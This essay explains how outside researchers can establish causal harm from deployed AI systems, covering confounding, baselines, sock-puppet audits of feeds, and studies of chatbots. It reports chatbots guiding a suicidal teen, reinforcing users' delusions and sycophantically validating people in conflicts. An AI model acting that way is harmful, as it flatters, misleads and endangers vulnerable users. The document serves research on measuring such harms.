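# How Outside Researchers Can Establish What a Deployed AI System Does to Its Users

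## What it means for a deployed AI system to cause a harm

Most people encounter artificial intelligence through recommendation feeds and chatbots. Feeds, such as those on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, select the videos or posts that each user sees next. Chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, reply to whatever a user types. Some users of each have suffered serious harm, including depression, delusions and suicide, and researchers, courts and legislatures want to know how far the products are responsible. The question is hard because people in distress also turn to feeds and chatbots, so a user who got worse while using one may have been getting worse already.

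The object of study is the deployed system, the product people use, which includes the model and its hidden instructions, filters, memory and interface. The same model can behave quite differently once a company has built it into an app. Researchers outside the company need to be careful about what "cause" means when they separate the system's effects from user demand, which is what users would have sought, said or done anyway, given their earlier preferences and condition.

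### Two court cases

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found YouTube and Meta, the owner of Instagram, liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman whom court documents identify as KGM. She began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). Her lawyers blamed design features: endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. KGM testified that she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, as she compared herself with others, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Meta answered that her troubles were separate from social media, pointed to a turbulent home life, and noted that none of her therapists had named social media as the cause. Talk 650 KSTE's *Meta And YouTube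 Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that both companies were appealing by July.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, alleged that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had guided him through preparations for his death and offered to help with a note, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT did not cause his death. Its filing, also covered in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), stated that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of significant risk factors for self-harm going back several years before he used it. By December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's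 Suicide* (2026).

Both companies argued, in effect, that the user was already heading for harm. That may be true of a given person without settling whether the product contributed. A history of depression raises the chance that someone would have come to harm without the product, but the product could still have made things worse, since it could do most of its damage to people who were already unwell. The plaintiffs' evidence is also incomplete. A transcript or a watch history can establish what the system delivered, but not how the same teenager would have fared without it. Courts have their own tests for single cases (KGM's lawyers had to prove only that negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm), and applying research findings to one person raises further problems.

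### Potential outcomes

Statisticians make the idea precise by giving each person two outcomes. Let Y stand for whether a person has a mental health crisis in a given year, with 1 for a crisis and 0 for none. Y(1) is the outcome that would follow if the person used the chatbot, and Y(0) the outcome that would follow if the same person, over the same period, did not. The causal effect for that person is

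Y(1) − Y(0).

A value of 1 means the chatbot causes a crisis that would not otherwise have happened. A value of −1 means it prevents one, and 0 means it makes no difference, either because the person stays well regardless or because the crisis happens regardless. OpenAI's defence amounts to claiming that Raine's value was 0.

Nobody can check such a claim directly. A person either used the chatbot that year or did not, so we can observe only one of the two outcomes. The other is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same user under a stated alternative. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" and described two ways around it. One is to assume that the thing under study stays the same between trials. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off can reasonably believe that the switch causes the light,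 because little else in the room changes from one second to the next. The assumption is harder to defend for people, particularly teenagers over several years, because they change between trials.

The other way is to give up on the individual and estimate an average over a group:

average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E means the average over everyone in the group. The right-hand side is what makes this useful. Some people can supply information about the average of Y(1) and different people about the average of Y(0), so long as the two sets are alike in every other way that matters.

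An average effect of zero can hide harm to individuals, though. In the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), Hernán and Robins describe an imaginary family of 20 in which ten would die if everyone received a heart transplant and ten would die if nobody did. The average effect is zero, but the transplant would kill six people and save six others. Similarly, a chatbot that caused crises in some users and prevented them in an equal number would look harmless in a study that measured only the average effect.

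The notation also assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on what other people do. This is doubtful for social media. Leaving Instagram probably affects a 13-year-old differently when the rest of her class is still on it than when half the class has left too, and a study of individuals who quit one at a time measures only the first effect.

### Why heavy users can look worse off when nothing has harmed them

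The obvious comparison, between people who use a system heavily and people who do not, can be badly misleading, as simple arithmetic shows.

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, 1,000 are vulnerable. Without any chatbot, 10% of the vulnerable people and 1% of the rest have a crisis in a year. A chatbot then becomes available that has no effect on anyone's chance of a crisis. Because they are lonely or awake at night, 60% of the vulnerable people become heavy users, compared with 10% of the rest.

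| | Vulnerable people | Other people | Total | Crises | Crisis rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 600 | 900 | 1,500 | 60 + 9 = 69 | 4.6% |
| Everyone else | 400 | 8,100 | 8,500 | 40 + 81 = 121 | 1.4% |

Heavy users have crises at more than three times the rate of everyone else, and the chatbot has caused none of them. The whole gap comes from who chose to use it. This is confounding: a cause shared by use of the system and the harm, here vulnerability, makes them go together without one causing the other. In general,

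observed gap = average effect on the heavy users + the gap that would have existed anyway.

In the example the observed gap is 3.2 percentage points, the effect is zero, and the remaining term accounts for all of it.

If researchers know who is vulnerable, they can compare heavy users with other people separately among the vulnerable and among the rest. Crises occur in 10% of vulnerable people and 1% of the rest, whether or not they are heavy users, so the false effect disappears. But vulnerability is hard to measure. Suppose a questionnaire identifies only half of the vulnerable people, among heavy users and others alike, and the researchers exclude those 500 people. Among the 9,500 who remain, 3.3% of heavy users and 1.2% of everyone else have crises. The ratio between the two groups' crisis rates has dropped only from about 3.2 to 2.7, and a reader who saw that the study had "controlled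 for mental health" might well attribute the remaining difference to the chatbot.

Confounding can also hide a real harm. Suppose the pattern of use is reversed, so that 10% of vulnerable people and 60% of the rest are heavy users, and heavy use doubles everyone's risk of a crisis. Then 2.3% of heavy users have a crisis, compared with 2.8% of everyone else, so heavy use of the chatbot appears to protect people even though it doubles their risk.

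Much of the existing evidence on chatbots is open to this problem. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which advises the state legislature, reviewed the research. It found a growing number of studies correlating chatbot use with emotional harm, but little evidence of a causal connection across a population. It still recommended legislation because it judged the harms to some users too severe to wait. That judgement about risk is defensible, but the correlations are still not estimates of an effect.

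### Compared with what?

Y(0) has so far meant "no chatbot", but that does not specify what the user does instead. A teenager who does not talk to ChatGPT at midnight might text a friend, watch videos or lie awake. As Holland put it, "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". Researchers compare a system with an alternative, called the baseline, and the same system can be harmful relative to one baseline and beneficial relative to another.

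Ben Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), makes this argument about several well-known results, including a paper in *Science* on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. Participants discussed a real personal conflict with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot, and those who got the sycophantic one were more convinced afterwards that they were right and less willing to apologise. Tappin accepts that the result measures the effect of more sycophancy compared with less. But in one experiment the researchers had instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's conduct as unjustified and morally unacceptable, which few people's confidants would do. If people would usually turn instead to a loyal friend or spouse, who may flatter them as much as the chatbot does, the experiment does not show whether they are worse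 off for having asked the chatbot.

In an experiment on loneliness that Tappin describes, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3 (an early OpenAI model), talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube, or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the GPT-3 and stranger groups, and did not fall in the other two. So the chatbot helped compared with watching YouTube, but made no clear difference compared with talking to a stranger. If the experiment had also included people who spent the 15 minutes with a friend, the chatbot might have looked harmful by comparison.

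Tappin thinks that no baseline is correct for every purpose, but that anyone who wants to know what chatbots are doing to society should compare them with whatever people would otherwise have been doing. This seems right for that question, but the comparison is difficult to make, as Tappin concedes, because little is known about what chatbot use replaces and because wide adoption changes the alternatives. For example, the friend someone would have called may also be busy with a chatbot.

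Having no chatbot is the wrong baseline for other questions. A regulator or a court often wants to know whether the company should have built the product differently, which means comparing the current version with another. Suppose 2.0% of some group would have a crisis with no chatbot, 1.8% with the current one, and 1.5% with a version that ends long late-night conversations. The current chatbot prevents crises compared with no chatbot but causes them compared with the safer design. A company could cite the first comparison and its critics the second, and both would be correct.

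Comparing use of a system with non-use and comparing one version with another therefore involve different estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity a study tries to estimate. Before choosing a method, researchers should define it by stating the outcome, the people, the period and the two alternatives being compared. The KGM trial came close to defining one unintentionally. US law shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so jurors had to set aside the content KGM saw and consider only the design. This points to a comparison with an Instagram that carried the same posts without the endless feed. The EU's AI Act is less definite. It prohibits manipulative techniques that lead people to take a harmful decision "that they would not have otherwise taken", but Tappin could find no statement in the Act or its guidelines of what "otherwise" refers to.

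The comparison must also specify which version of the system is meant. Hernán and Robins point out that "a heart transplant" has no single effect if the result depends on the surgeon. The same problem applies to "ChatGPT", a name that has covered many models and sets of safeguards.

### From the system's behaviour to the user's harm

To show that a deployed system harmed its users, researchers must establish three linked claims, and most studies can establish only one or two of them.

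The response link is what the system does when a user behaves in a given way, such as what a feed recommends after an account watches ten dieting videos, or what a chatbot replies when someone mentions suicide after two hours of conversation. Because the effect is on the system's output, researchers can run an experiment close to Holland's light switch, in which they set up two fresh accounts, vary one thing, and compare the results. They need many repetitions, because two accounts with identical histories will not receive identical recommendations, and chatbots vary their replies.

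The exposure link is what real users receive. A feed might respond very harmfully to a pattern of behaviour that almost no one exhibits, or only mildly harmfully to one that millions do. A researcher who knows how the feed responds still doesn't know how often real users trigger that response, or how much of the resulting content they would have looked for anyway.

The outcome link is what then happens to those people, such as whether they sleep less, become depressed, leave their friends, or get help. Courts and parents care about this link most, but even an alarming record of what appeared on the screen cannot establish it. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals to help and the passages that the Raine family quoted in their complaint both concern exposure. Neither shows what the outcome would have been under any alternative.

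### The feedback loop

The causal links run in both directions. Suppose a girl watches one dieting video to the end. The feed then offers three more, and she watches two. Its next recommendations depend on a history that now includes three dieting videos. After six months the feed may be full of dieting content. The company can accurately say that it is showing her what she watches, but its earlier recommendations partly shaped her choices. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) describes consumption on YouTube as an unobserved combination of users' preferences and the platform's design, each of which influences the other.

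Chatbots have the same loop on a shorter cycle. Each reply becomes part of the text from which the model generates the next, so when a conversation turns dark, that content influences later replies. Memory features can extend this influence to later conversations.

The loop undermines an otherwise sensible way to correct for confounding, which is to match users with similar watch histories on the theory that they have similar demand. Holland separates variables whose values are settled before exposure from those that exposure can change, and a watch history is the second kind as soon as the first recommendation arrives. If a researcher matches two girls on their histories at month six and compares them in month seven, the comparison leaves out whatever the feed did in the first six months. If the researcher doesn't match on histories, the confounding remains. The researcher needs a measure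 of demand from before the person first used the system, but for someone like KGM, who started at age six, there is hardly any earlier period to measure.

### What outsiders cannot see

Companies hold most of the evidence that would help show whether a system caused harm. Their internal logs record what the system offered each user as well as what the user chose. Researchers who track volunteers' browsing usually see only the choices, so, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues note, they cannot rule out that a platform recommends more extreme material than people click on. Chat transcripts are private unless users donate them or they are disclosed in a lawsuit, and even then access can be partial. In the Raine case, OpenAI argued that the complaint quoted the chats selectively, then filed the transcripts under seal, as it explained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). The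 family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

Outsiders also lack a reliable record of versions. JCOTS warns that findings from different dates may not be comparable because companies keep changing their chatbots' features and policies. Some changes are silent updates, which the company neither announces nor labels. A researcher who collects data from March to June may be unknowingly averaging results from several versions of a chatbot.

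Random assignment is the most important tool that outside researchers lack. A company can give one version of a feed to a random half of its users and another version to the rest. The two halves will then be similar, including in their share of vulnerable people, so any later difference in outcomes beyond what chance would produce is the effect of the version. Outside researchers normally cannot run such an experiment inside a company's product, or see the results when the company runs one. They can open their own accounts and decide how those accounts behave, which lets them study the response link.

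## Test accounts on recommendation feeds

A sock puppet is an account that researchers run while posing as an ordinary user to record what a system returns. Researchers invent the puppet's tastes, so they know them exactly and can see what the feed adds.

*Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) used test accounts to investigate a fear among parents in Kyrgyzstan that YouTube steers their children away from Kyrgyz and towards Russian. Observing what the children watched could not have settled this, since they may simply prefer Russian cartoons. Test accounts that watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons tended to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than brand-new accounts did. Scarcity alone cannot explain the difference, because although Kyrgyz videos are probably scarcer than Russian ones, both sets of accounts drew on the same supply.

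### How an audit works

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) tested whether buttons such as "Not interested" have any effect. They followed the usual steps.

1. Researchers create accounts, often in breach of the platform's terms of service, and give each one a profile. Depending on the platform, this might include a name, a date of birth and an internet address in a particular place.
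2. They train each account on chosen content. Liu and colleagues had each account watch 40 videos on one topic, such as the political left or the alt-right, for up to 30 minutes a video.
3. Each account then acts by a fixed rule. One group pressed "Not interested" on the first homepage recommendation from a channel on its topic. Other groups disliked videos or deleted them from their watch history, and a control group only refreshed the page.
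4. Software records what the platform recommends along the way.
5. The researchers compare the groups. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's homepage recommendations on average, more than any other rule. No rule made much difference to the recommendations beside a playing video.

The comparison also has to allow for chance differences between identical accounts. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) first ran pairs of accounts with the same settings and behaviour, and counted how many videos appeared in only one of the two feeds. It then changed one account's location, viewing time, likes or follows. A change counts as affecting the feed if it makes the pair differ by more than identical accounts do.

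### Why audits of YouTube disagreed

*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) tested whether YouTube leads people towards political extremes. The researchers trained 100,000 test accounts, each on 100 videos from one of five political positions, and then had each account follow YouTube's "up next" recommendations for 20 steps. They scored each video from −1 (left) to +1 (right) based on which politicians and other partisan figures were followed by the people who shared it on Twitter. Among the right-wing videos that right-wing accounts watched, the average score rose from 0.78 to 0.83 as the accounts followed the recommendations. The paper concluded that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content".

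Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) softened this claim in the journal version, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They reported an equivalent rise from 0.77 to 0.79 and judged it too small to be important. But they did find that channels already listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic supplied 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth. At least one such recommendation reached 36.1% of puppets. This share is much higher because each puppet collected about 80 recommendations along its trail.

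Other audits reached quite different conclusions. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) found that YouTube's recommendations leaned left, while Haroon and colleagues had found that they leaned right. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) suspected that the audits disagreed because their methods differed. They trained puppets on 32 videos, either fringe ones or popular ones on the same subjects, then loaded a single "seed" video and followed the recommendations from it for ten steps. To test each design choice, they ran two versions within seconds of each other and checked whether the results differed by more than those of identical puppets.

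| Design choice | Versions compared | Detectable change in recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Seed video | Fringe or popular | Yes: 1.5 to 2.9 million in average views |
| Training videos | Fringe or popular | Yes: 0.8 to 1.8 million in average views |
| Depth | First or tenth step | Yes: average views of 13.7 million at the first step, 6.0 million at the tenth |
| Watch history | Kept or cleared after training | Yes: in popularity and subject |
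| Account | Logged in, or browser cookies only | No |
| Viewing time | From 100% down to 10% of each video | No |
| Opening a video | Real click, or loading its address | No |

The single seed video had more influence than the 32 training videos before it, which suggests that YouTube gives heavy weight to whatever a user watched last. Depth alone could reverse a conclusion, because the recommended videos were popular and varied at the first step but less popular and more uniform by the tenth. An auditor who stopped after one step might report that YouTube favours the mainstream, while one who went ten steps might report a rabbit hole.

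The "No" rows are less certain than they look because they rest on only four crawls per version. When accounts watched a quarter of each video instead of half, the 95% interval for the change in average views was −3.5 to +1.5 million, which is wide enough to include an effect as large as the seed's. Chandio and colleagues suggest that the two political audits may have reached conflicting results because they differed in account handling, viewing time and seed choice. Their own tests support seed choice as an explanation much more than viewing time.

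Results from one platform or year may not hold for another. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated a TikTok audit from more than three and a half years earlier, they found that viewing time had the strongest effect of anything they tested. In the earlier audit, following an account had mattered most. Repeating the audit took about nine person-months, partly because TikTok's pages had changed. The choice of metric alone could also produce completely different findings. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a more recent TikTok audit, still lists poor reproducibility and short-lived results among the method's limitations.

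### Holding behaviour fixed

A feed might also treat people differently because of who they appear to be. It might show a 15-year-old more dieting videos than a 35-year-old who watches and likes exactly the same things. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, give this effect a precise definition, which they call the policy-conditional signal response:

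Δπ(s1, s0) = E[Y | S = s1, π] − E[Y | S = s0, π].

Here S is a signal that the platform can see or infer, such as a declared age, and s1 and s0 are two values of it, perhaps 55 and 25. The policy π is the rule that determines what the account does with each post. Y is a summary measure of the posts the account then receives, such as the share that are toxic, and E is the average over many runs.

It matters that π is the same in both terms. Suppose researchers compare a puppet that declares an age of 25 and likes posts about climate protests with one that declares an age of 55 and likes posts about gun rights. Their feeds will differ, but the researchers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the ages and how much from the likes. Studies of real people have the same problem, because older and younger users behave differently, and the feedback loop complicates those studies further.

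Accounts that follow the same rule can still act differently. If the platform shows the "older" account different posts on the first day, the rule will produce different likes, which will alter the second day's feed. The definition rightly includes these knock-on effects, because a real user who changed only a birth date would experience them too.

### The audit of X

Morosini and colleagues applied this design to X, formerly Twitter, over 24 days from the US presidential election of 5 November 2024. They wrote 14 personas, drawing age, sex, race, education and location from census data and political outlook from a Pew Research Center typology. They used each persona as a prompt for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which read every post its account was shown and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. *AutoLike* (2025) notes that earlier test accounts often ran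 on static scripts, which might, for instance, like anything with a particular hashtag.

Each persona had 80 planned accounts in four groups. One group gave X the persona's own details. The other three each changed one detail: the date of birth, the display name (to suggest a different gender) or the IP address location. The prompt stayed the same, so GPT-4o kept acting as, for example, a man from Arizona even when the account displayed a woman's name. Of the 1,120 planned agents, 826 ran, because many accounts failed X's verification at sign-up. Those 826 agents recorded more than 200,000 posts.

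Each account split its time between X's For You feed, which an algorithm selects and ranks, and its Following feed, which lists posts from followed accounts in reverse chronological order. The table shows how the share of each kind of post changes when an account moves from Following to For You.

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | All personas | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
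|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% | +80% | No clear change |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32% | +37% | +26% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% | +22% | +25% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14% | +18% | +9% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | No clear change | No clear change | −17% |

These changes are relative, so the 39% rise in toxic posts is an increase from 3.9 posts in a hundred to about 5.4. The political pattern is more striking because For You showed both sides more right-leaning posts, which means X was not simply showing people what they agreed with.

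The Following feed is a rather odd baseline, though, because GPT-4o chose whom each account would follow from a page of X's own suggestions before the experiment. The agents followed only 13 more authors in total during the experiment, so a different starting list could have changed every figure in the table. For You also includes posts from people the account does not follow, so the figures measure the whole effect of switching feeds, of which ranking is one part.

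Age, gender and location made little difference on average. Morosini and colleagues estimated 18 effects on the gap between the two feeds, and two were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. An older age added 0.8 percentage points to the gap in toxic posts, and a more urban location subtracted 1.6 points from the gap in polarising posts. Neither effect remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

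The results were different for individual personas. Of 252 effects, 26 passed the threshold, about twice as many as chance would produce, and for all six kinds of content studied, joint tests rejected the hypothesis that the signals had no effect. Effects in opposite directions seem to have averaged out across personas. However, each estimate rests on only about 15 accounts per group, and Morosini and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory.

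### Do the agents' biases cancel out?

GPT-4o may misjudge what a conservative man from Arizona would do on X. Morosini and colleagues argue that such errors do not invalidate the comparisons of age, gender and location, because the model's biases cancel when they compare a persona with itself. In discussing limitations, they restrict this claim to "additive" bias. This restriction is important because other kinds of bias may not cancel.

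Let Y1 and Y0 be the share of toxic posts that a real user of this type would receive with an older and a younger declared age. Suppose the agent's unrealistic behaviour adds an amount b to both. Then

(Y1 + b) − (Y0 + b) = Y1 − Y0,

and the bias does disappear. But if the behaviour adds b1 in one case and b0 in the other, the audit reports the true effect plus b1 − b0.

A feed might show older users extra toxic posts only if they open a lot of reply threads. A real user who seldom opens replies would get 4% toxic posts at either age, while an agent that opens them constantly would get 5% with the younger age and 7% with the older one. The audit would report that the older age adds two percentage points, when it adds nothing for the real user.

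Something like this could easily have happened on X. The agents opened the replies to 57% of posts, although the prompt had asked for some active response to only one in five. Most people presumably open far fewer. The audit's finding that effects vary by persona also counts against the cancellation claim, since it suggests that X's response to a signal depends on the kind of user who sends it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the signals also changed in different ways. One persona's age went from 30–49 to over 65, and another's went from 50–64 to under 30. Still, if a signal's effect depends on how the user behaves, an agent that doesn't behave like a real user can give a wrong estimate of that effect.

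Random assignment still makes the comparison a sound experiment on accounts that behave as these agents did, whether or not the biases cancel. The claim that they cancel would give a reason to extend the result to real people only if X responds to age or gender in the same way however an account behaves. Morosini and colleagues accept that the agents' habits may have affected the size of the differences between the two feeds.

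### Detection and interference

Platforms try to catch automated accounts, and they may treat suspected ones differently without blocking them. Morosini and colleagues added human-like pauses and varied when the accounts logged on. They also checked that accounts in all four groups stayed active for about the same length of time, so bans did not distort the comparison. That check would not reveal whether the platform had recognised all the accounts as bots and given them all unusual feeds.

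Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to request TikTok's own records of what their bots had done. The records suggested that in some scenarios the recommender may not have used the bots' likes and follows at all. The follow button on TikTok's website also did not seem to work, even for non-bot accounts. Without those records, an auditor could conclude that likes have little influence on recommendations even if TikTok had never taken the bots' likes into account.

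Test accounts can also interfere with one another. Recommenders learn partly from what similar users watch, and 80 accounts running on one prompt are extremely similar. If the activity of the "older" accounts affects what the "younger" ones see, the two groups' feeds will look more alike than they otherwise would, and the study could miss a real effect of age.

Interference can also occur within one account, if the account's activity on one feed changes what the other feed shows. Morosini and colleagues reasoned that this would make the two feeds steadily more alike. The excess of polarising posts in For You was 48% on the first day and 33% over the first week, and then held steady. They read the plateau as evidence against interference between the feeds, but interference that reached its full effect within a week would produce the same plateau.

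### From puppets to real users

Even a flawless audit covers only the response link, for the users whom the researchers have specified. The exposure link also depends on how common each type of user is:

average exposure = sum over user types of (share of users of that type × what the system serves to that type).

Puppet accounts can show what a feed recommends to users who behave in a certain way, but not how common those users are. Haroon and colleagues blur the two in the summary of their 2023 paper, where they write that 36.1% of "users" encountered problematic recommendations. The figure is a share of puppets, all of which followed the "up next" recommendation every time. Bots that start by repeating a real person's viewing history are more realistic, but researchers still need to know how common such people are.

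The personas on X also did not reflect the makeup of the public. Four of the 14 belonged to the "Outsider Left", a young and liberal group that makes up 10% of Americans, and none belonged to the "Stressed Sideliners", a politically disengaged group that makes up 15% of adults. A sample with more right-leaning personas would probably have produced a much smaller overall figure for toxic posts. All the accounts were new, and X may rely more on profile details when an account has little history.

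Real users may also never do what a puppet was programmed to do. When Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the US, 44% did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. The button's 88% reduction therefore shows how YouTube responds when the button is used, but it is weak evidence about what appears on most people's homepages.

Researchers also cannot use test accounts to measure how the content affects people. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not study changes in attitudes or behaviour, and they call for research with actual YouTube users over time.

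## Test conversations with chatbots

Researchers can also pose as users of a chatbot, but they have less control over the test than they do with a feed. A sock puppet on YouTube can watch the same 40 videos in every test. In a conversation, the tester's second message has to respond to the chatbot's first reply, which is worded differently each time, so two conversations that open with the same message soon diverge.

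Each reply also depends on hidden instructions, memory and every earlier turn, so a bad reply at turn 15 may result from something the chatbot wrote at turn 3. Sending single messages avoids this complication but misses problems that appear only in long conversations. To study long conversations at scale, researchers usually have a second language model play the user, which raises the separate problem of how realistic the simulated user is.

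### The app and the API

Most researchers test chatbots through the API, the programming interface that software developers use, rather than through the app. The API is cheap and easy to automate, and it lets researchers control settings such as temperature, which governs how random the replies are. A review cited in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) found that 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy relied mainly on APIs. Ordinary users use the app, which is the full deployed system and may include a router that moves some conversations to a different model.

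Auditors who cannot test an app at scale can try to build a copy of it by giving a publicly available model the app's hidden instructions. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) did this with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. The copy and the real Rufus agreed more than 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty, though the copy ran on a different model. But the copy had no access to Amazon's product pages, so the researchers could not use it to check whether Rufus answered shoppers correctly. They also advise against judging a copy on anything that the real product's guardrails are meant to control, which rules out many questions about harm.

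### GPT-4o and GPT-5 over 20 turns

OpenAI offers API versions of its models that are supposed to match ChatGPT. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested whether they do. The researchers took the user's 14 opening messages from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench. In one, the user has slept two hours and feels that elevators are responding to their thoughts. Others raise conspiracy theories about vaccines or weather control. Kimi K2, an open model, then played a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking but was not supposed to start it.

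Each opening started four 20-turn conversations, one with each model (GPT-4o and GPT-5) through each interface (the app and the API), for a total of 56 conversations. For the app, research assistants copied every message by hand between Kimi K2 and ChatGPT. Two research assistants graded each reply for four negative behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushback, de-escalation, changing the subject and referral to help). They scored each instance from 1 to 3 and could record several in one reply. The table gives average points per turn, with 95% margins of error for the totals.

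| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.7 ± 2.9 | 7.4 ± 2.6 | 2.0 ± 1.3 | 2.3 ± 0.8 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.6 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| All positive behaviours | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 2.4 ± 1.4 | 5.1 ± 1.6 | 3.2 ± 1.3 |
| Referral to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o's negative score was about 70% higher through the API than in the app. GPT-5's was lower through the API, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. An API test alone would have exaggerated how much users gained from the newer model, because GPT-4o's negative score was more than six times GPT-5's through the API but only about three times GPT-5's in the app.

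The models' behavior also changed during the conversations, which these averages don't show. At first, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated more through the API than in the app, but the gap had closed by about turn 15. In the app, GPT-4o's referrals to help peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent towards the end. A five-turn test could therefore have made GPT-4o look more careful than GPT-5 about referrals.

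The grading was fairly noisy. The correlation between the two human graders was 0.41 across individual behaviours and 0.52 for the positive and negative totals, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For harmful advice it was only 0.09. The assistants who pasted messages into ChatGPT also graded its replies, so they knew which ones came from the app. That could have biased the comparison, but GPT-5 graded the same transcripts and produced the same overall pattern.

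Kirgis and colleagues could not hold the rest of the system constant. They had to take OpenAI's word that the app and API used the same model, and they could not see differences in instructions, filters or routing. The study measures the combined effect of these differences without identifying which mattered. Kimi K2 also responded to whatever each chatbot wrote, so a small early difference could grow over the conversation. The app tests used temporary chats, which prevent one conversation from influencing another, so they could not reveal any effect of memory.

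### Sycophancy in four apps

Klem and Peters ran a much larger comparison, using single messages. They took posts from Am I the Asshole?, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge who was in the wrong. They sent 1,000 posts in which readers had blamed the poster to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, through both app and API. GPT-4o then judged whether each reply validated the poster, softened its criticism, or accepted the poster's framing of events.

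For a fourth measure, moral sycophancy, the researchers described another 1,000 conflicts twice, once from each side, and asked for a verdict without an explanation. They counted a chatbot as sycophantic if it cleared the narrator of wrongdoing both times. The study collected 57,000 responses in all. The table lists the API rate first and the app rate second.

| | ChatGPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
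|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 96% → 96% | 82% → 93% | 74% → 89% | 89% → 90% |
| Softened criticism | 75% → 92% | 33% → 64% | 39% → 61% | 40% → 46% |
| Accepted framing | 63% → 93% | 45% → 60% | 63% → 59% | 62% → 63% |
| Moral sycophancy | 20% → 45% | 22% → 38% | 11% → 21% | 82% → 43% |

The apps were generally more sycophantic than the APIs, but DeepSeek's moral sycophancy fell by almost half in its app. Klem and Peters suggest that companies encourage sycophancy by instructing their apps to be warm. They also suggest a cultural explanation for the drop at DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Their study design cannot test either explanation, and the cultural one would also have to account for DeepSeek's API being the most sycophantic of the four.

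The moral sycophancy results are the most reliable because the chatbots gave one-word verdicts that did not need a judge, although few people ask a chatbot for one. GPT-4o judged the other measures, and it agreed with the shared label of two human annotators on only 64% to 73% of replies. It labeled 52% of one set of replies as accepting the user's framing, while the humans labeled 30% that way. If GPT-4o made the same mistakes on app and API replies, the rates would be too high, but the gaps between app and API could still be about right. If it mistook a warmer tone for sycophancy, and the apps were warmer, the gaps would be too large as well.

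Klem and Peters could not set the temperature in any of the apps, or ChatGPT's reasoning effort in either the app or the API. Setting the API temperature to zero for the other three models did not change which differences were statistically significant. On 5 May 2026, partway through the study, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5 as ChatGPT's default. Klem and Peters explicitly selected GPT-5.3 from then on, which kept their comparison consistent. But they collected all the moral sycophancy data after the switch, so ChatGPT's 45% comes from a model that users no longer received by default.

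There is also no standard correction for turning an API result into an app result. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found systematic differences between the two settings in how ChatGPT and Gemini moderate sensitive statements, and Klem and Peters report that the apps were stricter. An app can thus be more cautious than the API about hate speech but more sycophantic about a quarrel. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested how far models endorse a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, one version of Grok scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. In a later round, the API score was still about 75, but the web score had fallen to almost zero.

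### When the app serves a different model

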